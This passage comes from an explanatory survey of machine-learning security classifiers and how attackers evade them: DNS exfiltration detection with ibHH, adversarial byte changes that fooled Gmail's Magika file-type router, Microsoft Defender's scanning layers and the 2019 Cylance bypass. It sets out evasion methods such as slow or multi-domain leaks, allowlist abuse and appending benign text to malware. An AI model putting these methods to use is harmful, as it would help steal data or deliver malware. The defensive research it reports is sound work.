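If `mal.com` had not been in the cache and the entry limit had been 0.05, for example, the first query's number of 0.42 would have been too high to add the domain. The resolver would have answered the query without counting it, and `mal.com` would have needed queries for about 20 different subdomains, on average, to enter the cache.

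An attacker who knows the hash function can calculate the numbers in advance and choose names accordingly. The attacker could then fill the cache with low-numbered decoys, or use names whose numbers are too high for the cache. This is an inference from the published algorithm, and no one has reported such an attack. Ozery and colleagues thought filling the cache with decoys was impractical even for someone who knew the function, because low numbers are a matter of chance. Mixing a secret random value into the hash would stop attackers from calculating the numbers in advance, with almost no extra computation.

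### Speed, memory and the slowest detectable leak

Ozery and colleagues compared ibHH with three earlier methods. The speeds and memory in this table come from one six-core machine and a public set of 35 million queries:

| Method | Queries per second | Memory | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ibHH | 603,448 | 1.6 MB | Counts different characters per domain for two minutes |
| Single-query model (Ahmed and colleagues) | 40,840 | 1.5 MB | Judges each name by its length, entropy and similar features |
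| Offline model (Nadler and colleagues) | 12,783 | 102 MB | Looks for unusual traffic over up to six hours |
| Compression (Paxson and colleagues) | 9,610 | 237 MB | Stores the queries and measures how far they compress |

ibHH is 47 times faster than the offline model and uses about a sixty-fourth of the memory. The offline model can in theory detect leaks as slow as 0.11 bytes a second, or 9.5 KB a day. But its result can arrive six hours late, and a fast leak does a lot of damage in that time. At 275 bytes a second, the attacker would have 5.9 MB before the alert.

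How slow a leak ibHH can detect depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Ozery and colleagues measured this on 5 billion queries from about 130,000 machines in 223 organisations. They chose 1% of the machines and added queries that imitated three real tools, including FrameworkPOS. The false positive rate here is the share of harmless machines that trigger an alert. They set each threshold on the first day's traffic to meet an allowed rate, and tested it on six later days. The last two columns convert the threshold into characters per window and into the amount that could leak each day just below it:

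| Allowed false positive rate | Slowest detectable leak | Characters per two-minute window | Loss per day just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 bytes/s | 84 | 60 KB |
| 0.1% | 5 bytes/s | 600 | 432 KB |
| 0.01% | 65 bytes/s | 7,800 | 5.6 MB |
| 0.001% | 275 bytes/s | 33,000 | 23.8 MB |

Reducing the allowed rate a thousandfold lets nearly 400 times as much data escape. A stolen card record takes at least 40 bytes, so the last column ranges from about 1,500 to 594,000 records a day. The stolen data would be somewhat smaller than these figures because ibHH counts the encoded text.

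In the test, allowlists lowered the actual false positive rate at the most sensitive setting to 0.37–0.38%. (The paper's discussion gives it as less than 0.04%, which does not match its table.) The classifier still flagged about 430 harmless machines in six days, alongside the 1,300 infected ones. A network with a single infected machine would have had the same 430 false alarms and only one real one, which is the base-rate problem. At an allowed rate of 0.1%, around 120 to 130 harmless machines triggered alerts.

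Judging each query on its own worked much worse at strict settings. At an allowed rate of 0.001%, the single-query model missed every machine that imitated FrameworkPOS or Denis, a backdoor that keeps contact with its operator through DNS. ibHH detected 97% and 92% of them, respectively. The simulated leaks were evidently fast enough to exceed even the highest threshold, so the test doesn't show how well ibHH would catch an attacker who stayed just below that threshold.

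### A test on 255 billion queries

For a more realistic test, Ozery and colleagues ran all four methods on recorded traffic from 753 organisations, about 255 billion queries over 21 days. They used the first seven days to set thresholds and the eighth to build an allowlist, which left 13 days for testing. With an allowed false positive rate of 0.1%, ibHH's threshold was 6 bytes a second. Nobody had labelled this traffic in advance, so they inspected the flagged domains by hand:

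| Method | Real detections | False alarms | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ibHH | 2 | 15 | 2,043 |
| Compression | 2 | 17 | 2,677 |
| Single-query model | 1 | 20 | 5,093 |
| Offline model | 2 | 31 | 57,125 |

ibHH raised 17 alerts in 13 days, and only 2 were real, but analysts can easily check that many. Because ibHH reports domains instead of queries, one alert can cover thousands of queries. Analysts couldn't keep up with the alerts from a web firewall. If the resolver blocks automatically, though, a false alarm cuts off the domain before anyone has looked at it.

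One of the real detections was a domain belonging to a security company that simulates leaks to test its customers' defences, and the other belonged to a VPN service that can send internet traffic through DNS queries, so neither was a theft. Ozery and colleagues suggest that the organisations in the test were unusually well protected. The test therefore provides good evidence about false alarms but very little about real thieves, and nobody knows how many leaks all four methods missed.

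The recordings came from Akamai, a large content delivery company where Ozery works. In *Akamai Develops Real-Time Detections for DNS Exfiltration*, Ozery (2023) describes the algorithm as part of the company's DNS security products and says it can handle more than a million queries a second. Most of the DNS leaks that Akamai's service detects are security exercises. According to the slides from February 2024, a wider deployment on Akamai's own resolvers was under way.

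### What allowlists exempt

The count cannot distinguish theft from legitimate software that behaves the same way. For example, antivirus programs often send the fingerprint of a suspicious file to their maker as a subdomain. On an earlier set of 50 billion queries, ibHH flagged ten domains at a threshold of 250 bytes a second, and six of them belonged to security companies. Blocking such a domain could stop an antivirus product from checking files.

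ibHH therefore depends on two allowlists. One contains the million most popular domains in the Tranco ranking, a public list that combines several measures of popularity. The other comes from a trial day, which Ozery and colleagues call peacetime, when ibHH runs without blocking anything. They assume that every domain it flags on that day is harmless and exempt it from then on. A single day is usually enough, because in 90% of the organisations more than 90% of the domains seen over eight days had already appeared on the first.

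ibHH's counting finds domains that receive a lot of data, but it relies mostly on the allowlists to decide which of them are suspicious. In a test at 10 bytes a second, in which it detected three leaking domains, ibHH raised 41 alerts without any allowlist. The Tranco list alone reduced that to 19, the peacetime list alone to 11, and both together to 4, including the three real ones.

They also create exemptions that an attacker could use. If malware is already leaking data on the trial day, its domain goes on the peacetime list, and the resolver will ignore it until someone builds a new list. Ozery and colleagues accept this risk by assuming that such traffic is negligible. An attacker could also buy an expired domain that is still in the popularity ranking, though this is an inference. About a third of the ranking's entries change each year, as Lee and colleagues note, so an operator who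 rarely updates the list would exempt many domains that are no longer popular and may have changed owners.

A third risk comes from services that let customers run name servers for their own subdomains. If ibHH exempts the service's domain, it also exempts every customer's subdomain. An operator could close these gaps by exempting only certain subdomain patterns, such as the format an antivirus product uses. That would require more rules and maintenance, and an attacker could imitate the format.

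Attackers can also trigger the alerts on purpose. Malware inside a network could look up long random subdomains of a legitimate domain that isn't on either list, so that the resolver blocks that domain. This steals no data, but it can cut the organisation off from a service it needs.

### Slow leaks and many domains

An attacker can avoid detection by sending data more slowly. Ozery gives one query every ten seconds as an example of the pace attackers use. At that pace, subdomains of 49 characters leak 4.9 bytes a second, just below the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Against the two higher thresholds, the attacker could use the longest names that DNS allows and still go undetected. Even the most sensitive setting offers little protection for small secrets, because an attacker sending just under 0.7 bytes a second can leak a 2 KB file of passwords in about 48 minutes.

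The two-minute reset makes this easier because the count returns to zero before a slow leak can add up. A longer window would not need much more memory, since the counters stay the same size. But harmless domains would also accumulate more characters, so the operator would have to raise the threshold or accept more false alarms. In tests with the threshold fixed at 10 bytes a second, 30-minute windows produced fewer alerts than two-minute windows, and ibHH missed one of the three leaks when it used the longer windows with a small cache.

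Ozery and colleagues suggest running several copies of ibHH with different thresholds, which is practical because each needs only 1.6 MB. They also regard the slower offline model as a useful addition. ibHH could stop a fast leak within minutes, and the offline model could find a slow one hours later. In theory, an attacker would then have to leak less than 0.11 bytes a second to avoid both. But the offline model needs more memory and a central store of queries, and its false alarms in the large test covered 28 times as many harmless queries as ibHH's.

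An attacker should find it easier to use more domains than to send data more slowly. ibHH keeps a separate count for each registered domain, so 100 domains that each receive just under 5 bytes a second could together receive almost 43 MB a day without an alert. This is an inference from how the method works, which Ozery and colleagues did not test. They plan a version that counts data per sending machine to catch leaks spread across domains. The cost of registering many domains would not deter every attacker, since the phishing group that Wong and Hastings studied could register thousands.

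Counting per machine would require a higher threshold than counting per domain, because ordinary browsing produces many different subdomains across hundreds of domains. Several machines may also share one address, in which case the resolver would add their traffic together.

ibHH also misses data that doesn't appear as new subdomains. An attacker could encode information in the type or timing of queries, or send one character at a time and reuse the same few subdomains. Ozery and colleagues argue that repeated queries would rarely reach the attacker, because the resolver answers them from its stored results. However, a domain's owner decides how long resolvers may store an answer and can ask them not to store it at all. Such a leak would need many more queries for the same amount of data, so a simple limit on queries per domain could slow it down.

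A program can bypass an organisation's DNS resolver by sending its queries over an encrypted connection to an outside resolver, which leaves the organisation's resolver with none of those queries to count. The US National Security Agency recommends blocking such connections and allowing encrypted DNS only to the organisation's own resolver, which can decrypt the queries. Blocking outside resolvers takes no extra computation per query, but the organisation has to find them first, and people on its network can no longer choose who handles their queries.

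More recent research has focused on learned models small enough to run on a DNS resolver. *From Graphs to Gates* (2025) proposes one such model, DNS-HyXNet, but still lists detecting unfamiliar data-leaking tools and running fast with little memory among the field's unsolved problems.

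## Gmail's file-type model and misrouted malware

Gmail has malware scanners that can analyse a document in depth, but they need too much computation to run on every attachment. Gmail therefore uses a small machine-learning model called Magika to identify each file's type, which helps determine which scanners the file goes to. In 2025, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind showed that changing a few bytes of a file could make Magika misidentify its type. They used this to get a malicious PDF through Gmail without having to defeat the PDF scanner.

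### Enough time but too many files

Security checks can delay email longer than web traffic because no user is waiting for a page to load. Gmail's Security Sandbox opens an attachment on an isolated virtual machine and watches for suspicious activity, such as changes to system files. According to Google's *Set up rules to detect harmful attachments*, this can delay a message by up to 3 minutes. An older feature, announced in *Early detection of phishing via delayed delivery* (2017), could hold a suspicious message for up to 4 minutes while Google tested its links. By comparison, Cloudflare's machine-learning firewall takes 275 microseconds to score an average request.

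Gmail's problem is the number of files. Google (2020) reported that Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, or about 500,000 a second. By Little's law, if each scan kept one processor core busy for a minute, Gmail would need about 30 million cores to keep up, and even one-second scans would require about 500,000. Google leaves the sandbox off by default and includes it only in certain editions of its business service.

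Elie Bursztein, who leads some of this work at Google, treats sandboxes as a supplement to faster scanners. In the slides for *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, he writes that Gmail must process millions of documents a second, each in milliseconds. That rate is several times the average over a week, so he may mean peak traffic.

### Three stages of scanning

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes a three-stage cascade. A fast signature check first looks for features of known malware. If it finds none, a router identifies the file's type, such as PDF or Windows program, and the file goes to one or more scanners that specialise in that type. A specialised scanner can be faster and more accurate because it only has to handle one kind of file.

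The signature check misses a lot of new malware. In 2020, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next, so Gmail relied on the specialised scanners to catch much of it. One of them, a machine-learning scanner for Office documents, takes each document apart, extracts any macros (small embedded programs) and analyses how they are built.

Bursztein reports that, of the malicious Office documents Gmail detected in 2021, the machine-learning scanner alone caught 36%, other scanners alone caught 12%, and both caught the remaining 52%. Suppose that a misrouted document misses the machine-learning scanner but the other scanners still check it. If the router makes mistakes on 1% of malicious Office documents, Gmail loses about 0.4% of its detections. If attackers can cause a mistake 90% of the time, it loses about 32%. A router that is 99% accurate on ordinary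 files can therefore still be a serious weakness.

### How Magika identifies a file

A file's name is poor evidence of its type, since anyone can change it. Older tools look for characteristic patterns in the contents instead. The best known, a Unix program called `file`, can recognise a PDF from its first few bytes but often has trouble with text. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which `file` recognises a line of JavaScript only if there are no spaces around the equals sign.

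Magika, trained on 24 million files of 113 types, reached an average F1 score of 99%, a measure that combines precision with the share of each type correctly found. The best older tool reached 88%, counting only the types it supported. With Magika, Gmail sends its Office scanners several million files a day that they would not otherwise have received.

The version of Magika in both papers reads 512 bytes each from the start, centre and end of a file, 1,536 in total. It ignores blank space at either end and pads short files. The neural network turns each byte into 128 numbers and processes the bytes in groups of four. For each of 256 learned features, it keeps only the strongest response from any group. It uses these 256 values to calculate a probability for each file type. If no type is probable enough, Magika reports generic text or unknown data.

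The model keeps only the strongest response for each feature, which may help explain why altering a few bytes can change the result. One altered group of bytes, anywhere in the sample, can replace the strongest response for many features at once. This explanation is inferred from the model's design, and neither paper tested it.

The model's weights take up about 1 MB, and it takes 5.77 milliseconds per file on one processor when handling files in bulk. At Gmail's volume, that would occupy about 2,900 cores. Fratantonio and colleagues considered reading more or longer samples, but this would have required more computation and more jumps between parts of large files. Because the sample size is fixed, a 300 MB file takes about as long as a 3 MB one.

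Magika's three samples together make up only 0.05% of a 3 MB file. It skips nearly everything between them, whereas a firewall's inspection limit leaves the end of a long request unread. Sampling works well for ordinary files because most formats are easy to recognise from a small part, but an attacker who wants to mislead the router knows exactly which bytes Magika reads.

Fratantonio and colleagues took many of the training files from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products. They left out any file that a product had flagged, because malware often disguises its type and would have made the labels unreliable. The 99% score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model identifies files whose makers are trying to hide their type. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the published model to find small changes that mislead it, and that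 making it resistant would take significant work.

### Changing a few bytes

Google published its file-type model, Magika, in February 2024 (*Magika*, 2024). Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail was running the same model, and confirmed it by sending several samples through Gmail and comparing the results. They could therefore carry out a white-box attack, preparing a file on their own computers before sending it to Gmail.

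Their search method adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Nasr had helped develop to attack language models. The gradient estimates how much a small change to each byte would increase the model's error. The program uses this estimate to choose promising positions, tries different values there, keeps the change that misleads the model most, and repeats. WAF-A-MoLE searched for disguised SQL injections in a similar way, but it had to make random changes and see which ones helped.

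Nasr and colleagues first tried this on 1,130 files, ten of each type, without checking whether the files would still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify a file 90% of the time. More than half of the files needed fewer than three changes.

The file also has to work after an attacker changes it. A PDF has to start with a recognisable header, and many formats contain lengths, pointers or checksums that must stay correct. But most formats have places where the content can change without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF or JavaScript file, file names in a ZIP archive and text fields in a PNG image. In most common binary formats, an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes among the first 2,048.

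Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes of this kind. Thirteen changes were enough for a 90% success rate in every format, and with more changes they could mislead Magika about every file. Office files needed the most changes.

These rates measure how often Magika was wrong, not how often malware reached an inbox. The 1,130 files came from Magika's test data, so they were presumably harmless. A mislabeled file also doesn't always go to the wrong scanner. If Magika mistakes an Excel file for a Word document, for example, the file might still go to an Office scanner.

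But misleading the router is much easier than deceiving a specialised scanner, which looks for malicious content. To get past the Office scanner, an attacker must disguise what a macro does without breaking it. The router only identifies the file's format, so the attacker can leave the malicious part alone and change a comment. Magika's developers also had not designed it to resist attacks.

### The test on Gmail

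To test whether misleading the router was enough to get malware delivered, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF through Gmail with the Gmail team's permission. They found that Gmail also checked file names. It refused any file with a name ending in `.exe` before Magika could examine it. Files with names ending in `.pdf` seemed to go straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would have classified them.

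They therefore removed the extension. To get past the signature check, they chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect. They altered it so that older file-type tools would not recognise it, then changed the bytes needed to mislead Magika. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

A file without an extension is less useful to an attacker, because many computers use the extension to choose which program opens a file. On Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, the file still opened in the PDF viewer because the system checked its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename the file.

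This one successful delivery shows that the attack was possible, but the 90% figure does not apply to Gmail's defences as a whole. Nasr and colleagues state that without the changes the file would have reached the right scanner, which would have detected it. However, their account of the test does not include a result for the same PDF with only its extension removed, which would have shown how much of the success came from misleading Magika.

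### Defences that an attacker could overcome

The obvious response was for Gmail to stop using the published model. An attacker could then no longer calculate the right changes directly, but could still train similar models, called substitutes, and look for changes that mislead them. Changes that mislead one model often mislead another, and researchers call an attack that relies on this a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues tested five defences against an attacker assumed to have Magika's code and a large collection of similar files.

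The first was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new version private. Attacks that changed ten bytes and were prepared on one substitute model made the private model misclassify files 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the model itself. But when the attacker trained enough substitutes and searched for changes that worked on all of them, the attack became almost as effective as before. Giving the private model a different architecture also made the attack harder, but using substitutes with varied architectures made it more effective again.

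Next, they changed which bytes the private model read. It still read 1,536, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes from the usual ones. Because the number of plausible positions is limited, an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes could raise the success rate above 90%. Sending test files to narrow down the positions reduced the number of substitutes needed.

Adversarial training, which worked fairly well for web firewalls, reduced Magika's accuracy too much. Training it to resist changes to ten bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist changes to fifteen lowered it to below 90%. When an attacker changed more bytes than Magika had been trained to resist, nearly every attack succeeded. At 300 billion files a week, a loss of two percentage points would mean about 6 billion more misidentified files a week, if Gmail's mix of file types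 resembled the test set.

The fifth defence altered the public model instead of the private one. Nasr and colleagues trained it to minimise

L = (classification error) + λ × (similarity of its gradients to the private model's)

where λ sets how much the similarity counts. The public model stays accurate, but its gradients no longer show an attacker which bytes to change in the private one. This helped against an attacker who used only the public model. An attacker who trained more models with the same formula could largely overcome it.

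### Scrambling the bytes with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method, and works as follows:

1. The program takes the usual 1,536 bytes and divides them into 96 blocks of 16.
2. It applies one round of AES to each block. A round substitutes bytes using a fixed table, rearranges them, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with a secret key.
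3. The model, which Google has trained on bytes scrambled with the same key, identifies the file type from the result.

Full AES uses at least ten rounds, after which the output looks random and a model could learn almost nothing from it. With one standard round, changing a byte affects only four bytes of its block, so much of the file's structure survives. Identical 16-byte blocks also always produce the same output, so the model can learn to recognise a common header. Nasr and colleagues tried another mode, in which each block's output also depends on the blocks before it, but that reduced accuracy considerably.

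An attacker who doesn't know the key has to train substitute models with other keys. Those models learn from differently scrambled bytes, so changes that mislead them are much less likely to mislead Gmail's model. The secret positions in the earlier defence had few enough possibilities that an attacker could cover them with substitute models, but even the shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

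Nasr and colleagues tested this against an attacker with 512 substitutes. Changing 50 bytes misled the protected model only about 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have been transfer attacks at all, since changing that many bytes at random can also cause errors. The table compares the main results:

| Model attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
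| Published Magika, any change allowed | All parameters | 5 | 90% |
| Published Magika, file must still work | All parameters | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained private model | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Private model with secret key | 512 substitutes | 50 | about 20% |

The paper's summary compares the second row with the last, but the attackers in those rows had very different knowledge, so the improvement comes partly from keeping the model private and partly from the scrambling. The scrambling probably accounts for most of the improvement, since an unscrambled private model offered little protection against an attacker with many substitutes.

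One round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file, so at 500,000 files a second it would occupy less than half a processor core. Nasr and colleagues report that one round reduces accuracy only slightly, while further rounds reduce it significantly. Google's engineers have added the defence to Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say that none of the attacks in the paper still work there.

The protection depends on the key and the model staying secret. Someone who obtained both could attack the model directly, as before. An attacker without them could still send Gmail a very large number of test files and learn from the results.

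Scrambling also doesn't help with polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format. The same file might run as a Python, PHP or shell script, depending on which program opens it. Magika returns only one type, which could be correct and still send the file to the wrong scanner. Gmail could run the scanners for the two or three most likely types, but doing so for every file would double or triple the scanning work, which the router is meant to reduce. Doing this only for files with no extension, or whose extension doesn't match their contents, would take less computation.

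### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues argue that a practical defence only has to make the router hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. They do not claim to have made Magika fully robust. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build models that no small change to the input can mislead, and they have not succeeded.

The prices of other attacks support this argument. According to Bursztein, criminals could buy kits for making malicious documents, including ways to evade antivirus products, for $400 to $5,000. An attacker who can buy such a kit has little reason to spend more on misleading the router.

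The number of changed bytes is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. A program can change 50 bytes as easily as five, and most formats have room for far more. Training the substitute models takes much more computation. Fratantonio and colleagues needed nearly seven days to train Magika on one graphics card, so training 512 models at that rate would take one card almost ten years. But Magika was already highly accurate after a few of its 30 passes through the data. With three passes each, the 512 models would take about a year on one card, or less than four days on a hundred.

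A well-funded group could afford that, though it would still fail about four times out of five with 50 changed bytes. The greater risk is that one group finds a working method and sells it. Each attack would then cost little, even if the research had been expensive. Google could respond by changing the key and retraining the model, which would take far less computation than training another 512 substitutes.

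### Publishing the model

Magika's published weights made the attack much easier. Google had made the model public about a year and a half before the study appeared, so anyone with some knowledge of machine learning could have carried out the same search. Without the weights, the attackers would have had to train substitute models or test one file after another on Gmail, which Google might have noticed.

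Nasr and colleagues argue, however, that open models let researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Fratantonio and colleagues had invited others to look for such attacks. Publication also made the tool useful outside Google. By November 2025 it had more than a million downloads a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), and VirusTotal runs it on every file it receives.

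Google now publishes one model and uses another in Gmail, which preserves most of these benefits. Nasr and colleagues conclude that, with a defence like theirs, access to the public model gives an attacker no advantage against the private one. They released the code for the defence because its security depends on the key, not on hiding the method. They kept the attack code private but offered to consider requests from universities.

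Outside researchers can test the public model, but only Google can measure how well the protected one works. Other organisations that use the public Magika to route files don't get the protection automatically, because each would have to train its own model with its own key.

### Reading more in less time

Magika reads only a small part of each file, partly to save time. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026) describes LABELER, a newer model from the security company CrowdStrike that identifies source code and other text files. LABELER reads the first and last 4 KB of a file, 5.3 times as much as the original Magika, yet in the paper's test it took 1.05 milliseconds per file, compared with 3.85 for Magika.

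LABELER saves time by simplifying the text before the neural network processes it. A small program splits the text into words and symbols and replaces each with a number from a vocabulary of 4,096. For example, it turns the 29 characters of `if len(sub_part) == camelPart` into nine items. The network represents each item with 16 numbers, whereas Magika uses 128 for each byte. LABELER's weights take up 715 KB, about 28% less than Magika's.

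The figure of 5.3 overstates how much more of the file reaches LABELER's network than Magika's. LABELER keeps at most 512 items from each 4 KB part. If all code were like the example, that would be about 1,650 characters, or 40% of the part. Magika has also changed since the first paper. The source code of Google's *magika 1.0.1* shows that the model now samples only the beginning and end of the file. A version for the programming language Elixir, also called *Magika*, gives the size of these samples as 1,024 bytes each. Nandan and colleagues tested Magika 1.0.1, so LABELER probably read four times as much as Magika did.

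The speed comparison has problems too. Nandan and colleagues timed both programs on random bytes, which may split into a very different number of items from real text. The bytes were already in memory, so the test left out the time needed to read them from disk, which was one reason Magika's designers chose short samples. The researchers also ran Magika through its Python interface. Google says its newer command-line version, written in Rust, can identify hundreds of files a second on one core. LABELER took 1.05 milliseconds per file, or about 950 files a second, so it may well be faster, but by how much is uncertain.

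LABELER was also more accurate in this test, with an average F1 score of 98% compared with Magika's 91%. But LABELER's training and test files came from the same collection, which probably favoured it. It handles only text, so it couldn't route the PDFs, Office documents and Windows programs that matter most to a mail service.

The comparison suggests that a fast classifier can read more than Magika does, at least if it specialises in one kind of file and simplifies the input with little computation. It doesn't show that reading more makes a classifier harder to mislead, because Nandan and colleagues tested no attacks. A longer sample contains more evidence of the true type, but it also gives an attacker more comments and names to change. Even 8 KB is less than 0.3% of a 3 MB file.

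## Judging files without running them

Antivirus software has to decide whether a program is safe before it opens. It usually judges the file by its contents, because running it on an isolated machine and watching it takes too long. But an attacker can change a program's contents without changing its behaviour. In 2019 two researchers used text from a video game to make a leading antivirus product accept most of the malware they tried.

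### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis inspects a file's contents without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the file and observes what it does. A static classifier for Windows programs typically examines the sizes of the file's sections, the system functions it uses, the text it contains and how random its bytes look. The analysis usually takes well under a second.

Many malware authors pack their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the code and adding a short routine that restores it in memory when the program starts. A static classifier then has little to examine except the routine and a block of random-looking bytes. The classifier can't treat packing as proof of malice, because some legitimate developers pack their software too. Attackers can also replace fixed values in the code with calculations whose results are hard to predict without running the program.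 *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites an experiment in which this method defeated virus scanners and a static detector.

Running the file avoids much of this, because packed ransomware still has to unpack itself and encrypt the victim's files. Microsoft runs suspicious programs in a sandbox and records the files they create or delete, the Windows settings they change, the network connections they make and any code they insert into other programs.

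Running files takes time and machines, as it did for Gmail. Microsoft's antivirus cloud service received billions of queries a day, according to the company's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018). Answering even one billion of them by running each file in a sandbox for one minute would keep roughly 694,000 machines busy all day. A minute may also be too short, because malware can wait longer before doing anything harmful.

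Emulation is a compromise in which the antivirus program simulates some of the file's instructions on the user's computer. In February 2018, emulation helped stop a new version of Emotet, a banking trojan. A model of 20 decision trees analyzed the sequence of simulated instructions on the first customer's computer and flagged the file. At least nine models in Microsoft's cloud also flagged it, and the cloud service sent the computer a command to block it.

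### Four layers in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which is built into Windows, checks files in a cascade that begins with small models on the device. If these can't classify a suspicious file, the device sends metadata to the cloud, including the file's size, partial fingerprints and behaviour during emulation. Larger models there (about 30 in 2018) combine this with Microsoft's data on the file from other computers. If the result is still uncertain, the service requests the file itself, analyses its full contents and may run it in a sandbox.

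| Layer | What it examines | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the device | Contents and emulated behaviour | Milliseconds |
| Cloud models using metadata | Description sent by the device | 312 ms |
| Cloud analysis of the uploaded file | Full contents | About 2 s to upload and 5 s to analyse |
| Execution in isolation | Behaviour in a sandbox | Blocking began 14 minutes after the first encounter |

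The first of these times comes from Microsoft's current documentation and the others from two ransomware cases in 2017. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes the faster case, in which a customer downloaded a new variant of the Spora ransomware disguised as a font. The file was new to the device, which flagged it as suspicious, stopped it from running and queried the cloud. A cloud classifier examined the uploaded file and estimated a more than 95% chance that it was malicious. The device removed the file eight seconds after the first query.

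Defender holds a suspicious file for 10 seconds by default, and administrators can extend this to as much as one minute. If no verdict arrives in time, Defender allows the file to run. Software on the device can still detect harmful behaviour, but only after the program has started.

The Spora verdict arrived about two seconds before the limit, if the countdown began with the first query. A larger file would have taken longer to upload. On a 10-megabit-per-second connection, a five-second analysis would leave time to upload only about 6 MB. An attacker could presumably exploit the time limit by making the file bigger, although the earlier layers might still catch it.

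The delay affects relatively few files. Microsoft's *What is a cloud security scan?* explains that Defender holds unfamiliar programs, scripts and macros from the internet for this check. Organisations that don't want to send their files to Microsoft can switch off sample submission, but Microsoft can then analyse only the metadata.

### Bad Rabbit and the 90% threshold

A verdict can also arrive in time but be too uncertain to act on. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how a user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new ransomware program disguised as a Flash update, at 11:17 on 24 October 2017. Defender held the file and uploaded it, and within seconds a neural network estimated an 81.6% probability that it was malware. The service blocked files only at 90% or above, so Defender let the file run.

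Microsoft then ran the file in a sandbox. A neural network that used the file's behaviour as well as its static features raised the probability to 90.7%, barely enough to block it. Nine customers had already become victims by the time a tenth downloaded the ransomware at 11:31 and Defender stopped it.

A threshold of 80% would have protected all of them, and Microsoft lets organisations choose a more aggressive setting if they accept more false positives. Waiting for the sandbox might have meant holding the file for up to 14 minutes. Few people would tolerate that delay for every unfamiliar program, since most programs they download are harmless.

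A late verdict mainly helps whoever receives the same file next, but about 96% of the malware files that Defender detected and blocked in 2017 appeared only once, on a single computer. Blocking the exact fingerprint of such a file would protect nobody else, though the sandbox results could still help Microsoft train its models to recognise similar files.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

The antivirus company Cylance relied heavily on a neural network that ran on the customer's computer. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, describes how two of the firm's researchers got malware past it. They could read each file's score in Cylance's log, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. They also found a way to call the scoring function directly, so they could test as many files as they liked without Cylance noticing. Microsoft had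 pointed out this risk the year before, when it explained why it kept its larger models in the cloud.

The network turned 7,000 features of a file into a single score. Many of those features depended on pieces of text in the file, which the security program looked up in a large table. Attackers can change text much more easily than most other features, because they can add it to the end of a program without affecting how it runs.

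A separate component compared each file with a few dozen known families of programs and could override the network when it found a close match. Skylight Cyber suspected that Cylance had added it to correct mistakes such as false positives. Disguising malware as one of the exempted programs looked impractical because it would have required matching thousands of features. But the list of exempted families included the name of an online game, later revealed as Rocket League. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the main network to accept the game. If so, text from the game might make other files look harmless.

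They bought the game and added its text to a modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. The score rose from −852 to 999. The exceptions list had helped them find the attack, but the attack worked by causing the main network to misclassify the file. Text from another game, Fortnite, also worked, so the network's bias probably wasn't limited to one exempted program.

Skylight Cyber reported that adding the text worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger test, it added the text several times to each of 384 malicious files, and Cylance marked 340 of them (88.54%) as harmless. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives the rate as over 83%, which may refer to files with the text added only once. In Cylance's own tests, the method worked half the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation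 Bypass* (2019), an advisory from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Even at 50%, an attacker would need only a couple of malicious files to get one through. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that the research and write-up together took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July without first telling BlackBerry Cylance. The company confirmed the problem but said it was "not a universal bypass", because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components (BlackBerry Cylance, 2019). However, the researchers had run some of the modified files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component had stopped the files.

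The company released a fix within three days. It added tampering checks to the code that extracts features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, a testing firm the company had asked to check the fix, tried the same method and others, and that the new version detected every variation. Skylight Cyber said in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but it could not test the business edition.

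CERT/CC expected the patch to stop attacks that used the published text, but thought attackers could almost certainly exploit the remaining features in similar ways. It recommended keeping signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning.

### Why added text can cancel out malicious code

Spam filters had the same weakness more than twenty years ago, when researchers got spam past them by adding words common in legitimate mail. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the problem to the first step in many static detectors, which is to add up a learned weight for every feature they recognise. In the simplest case, such as the firewall that Floris and colleagues trained, that total is the score.

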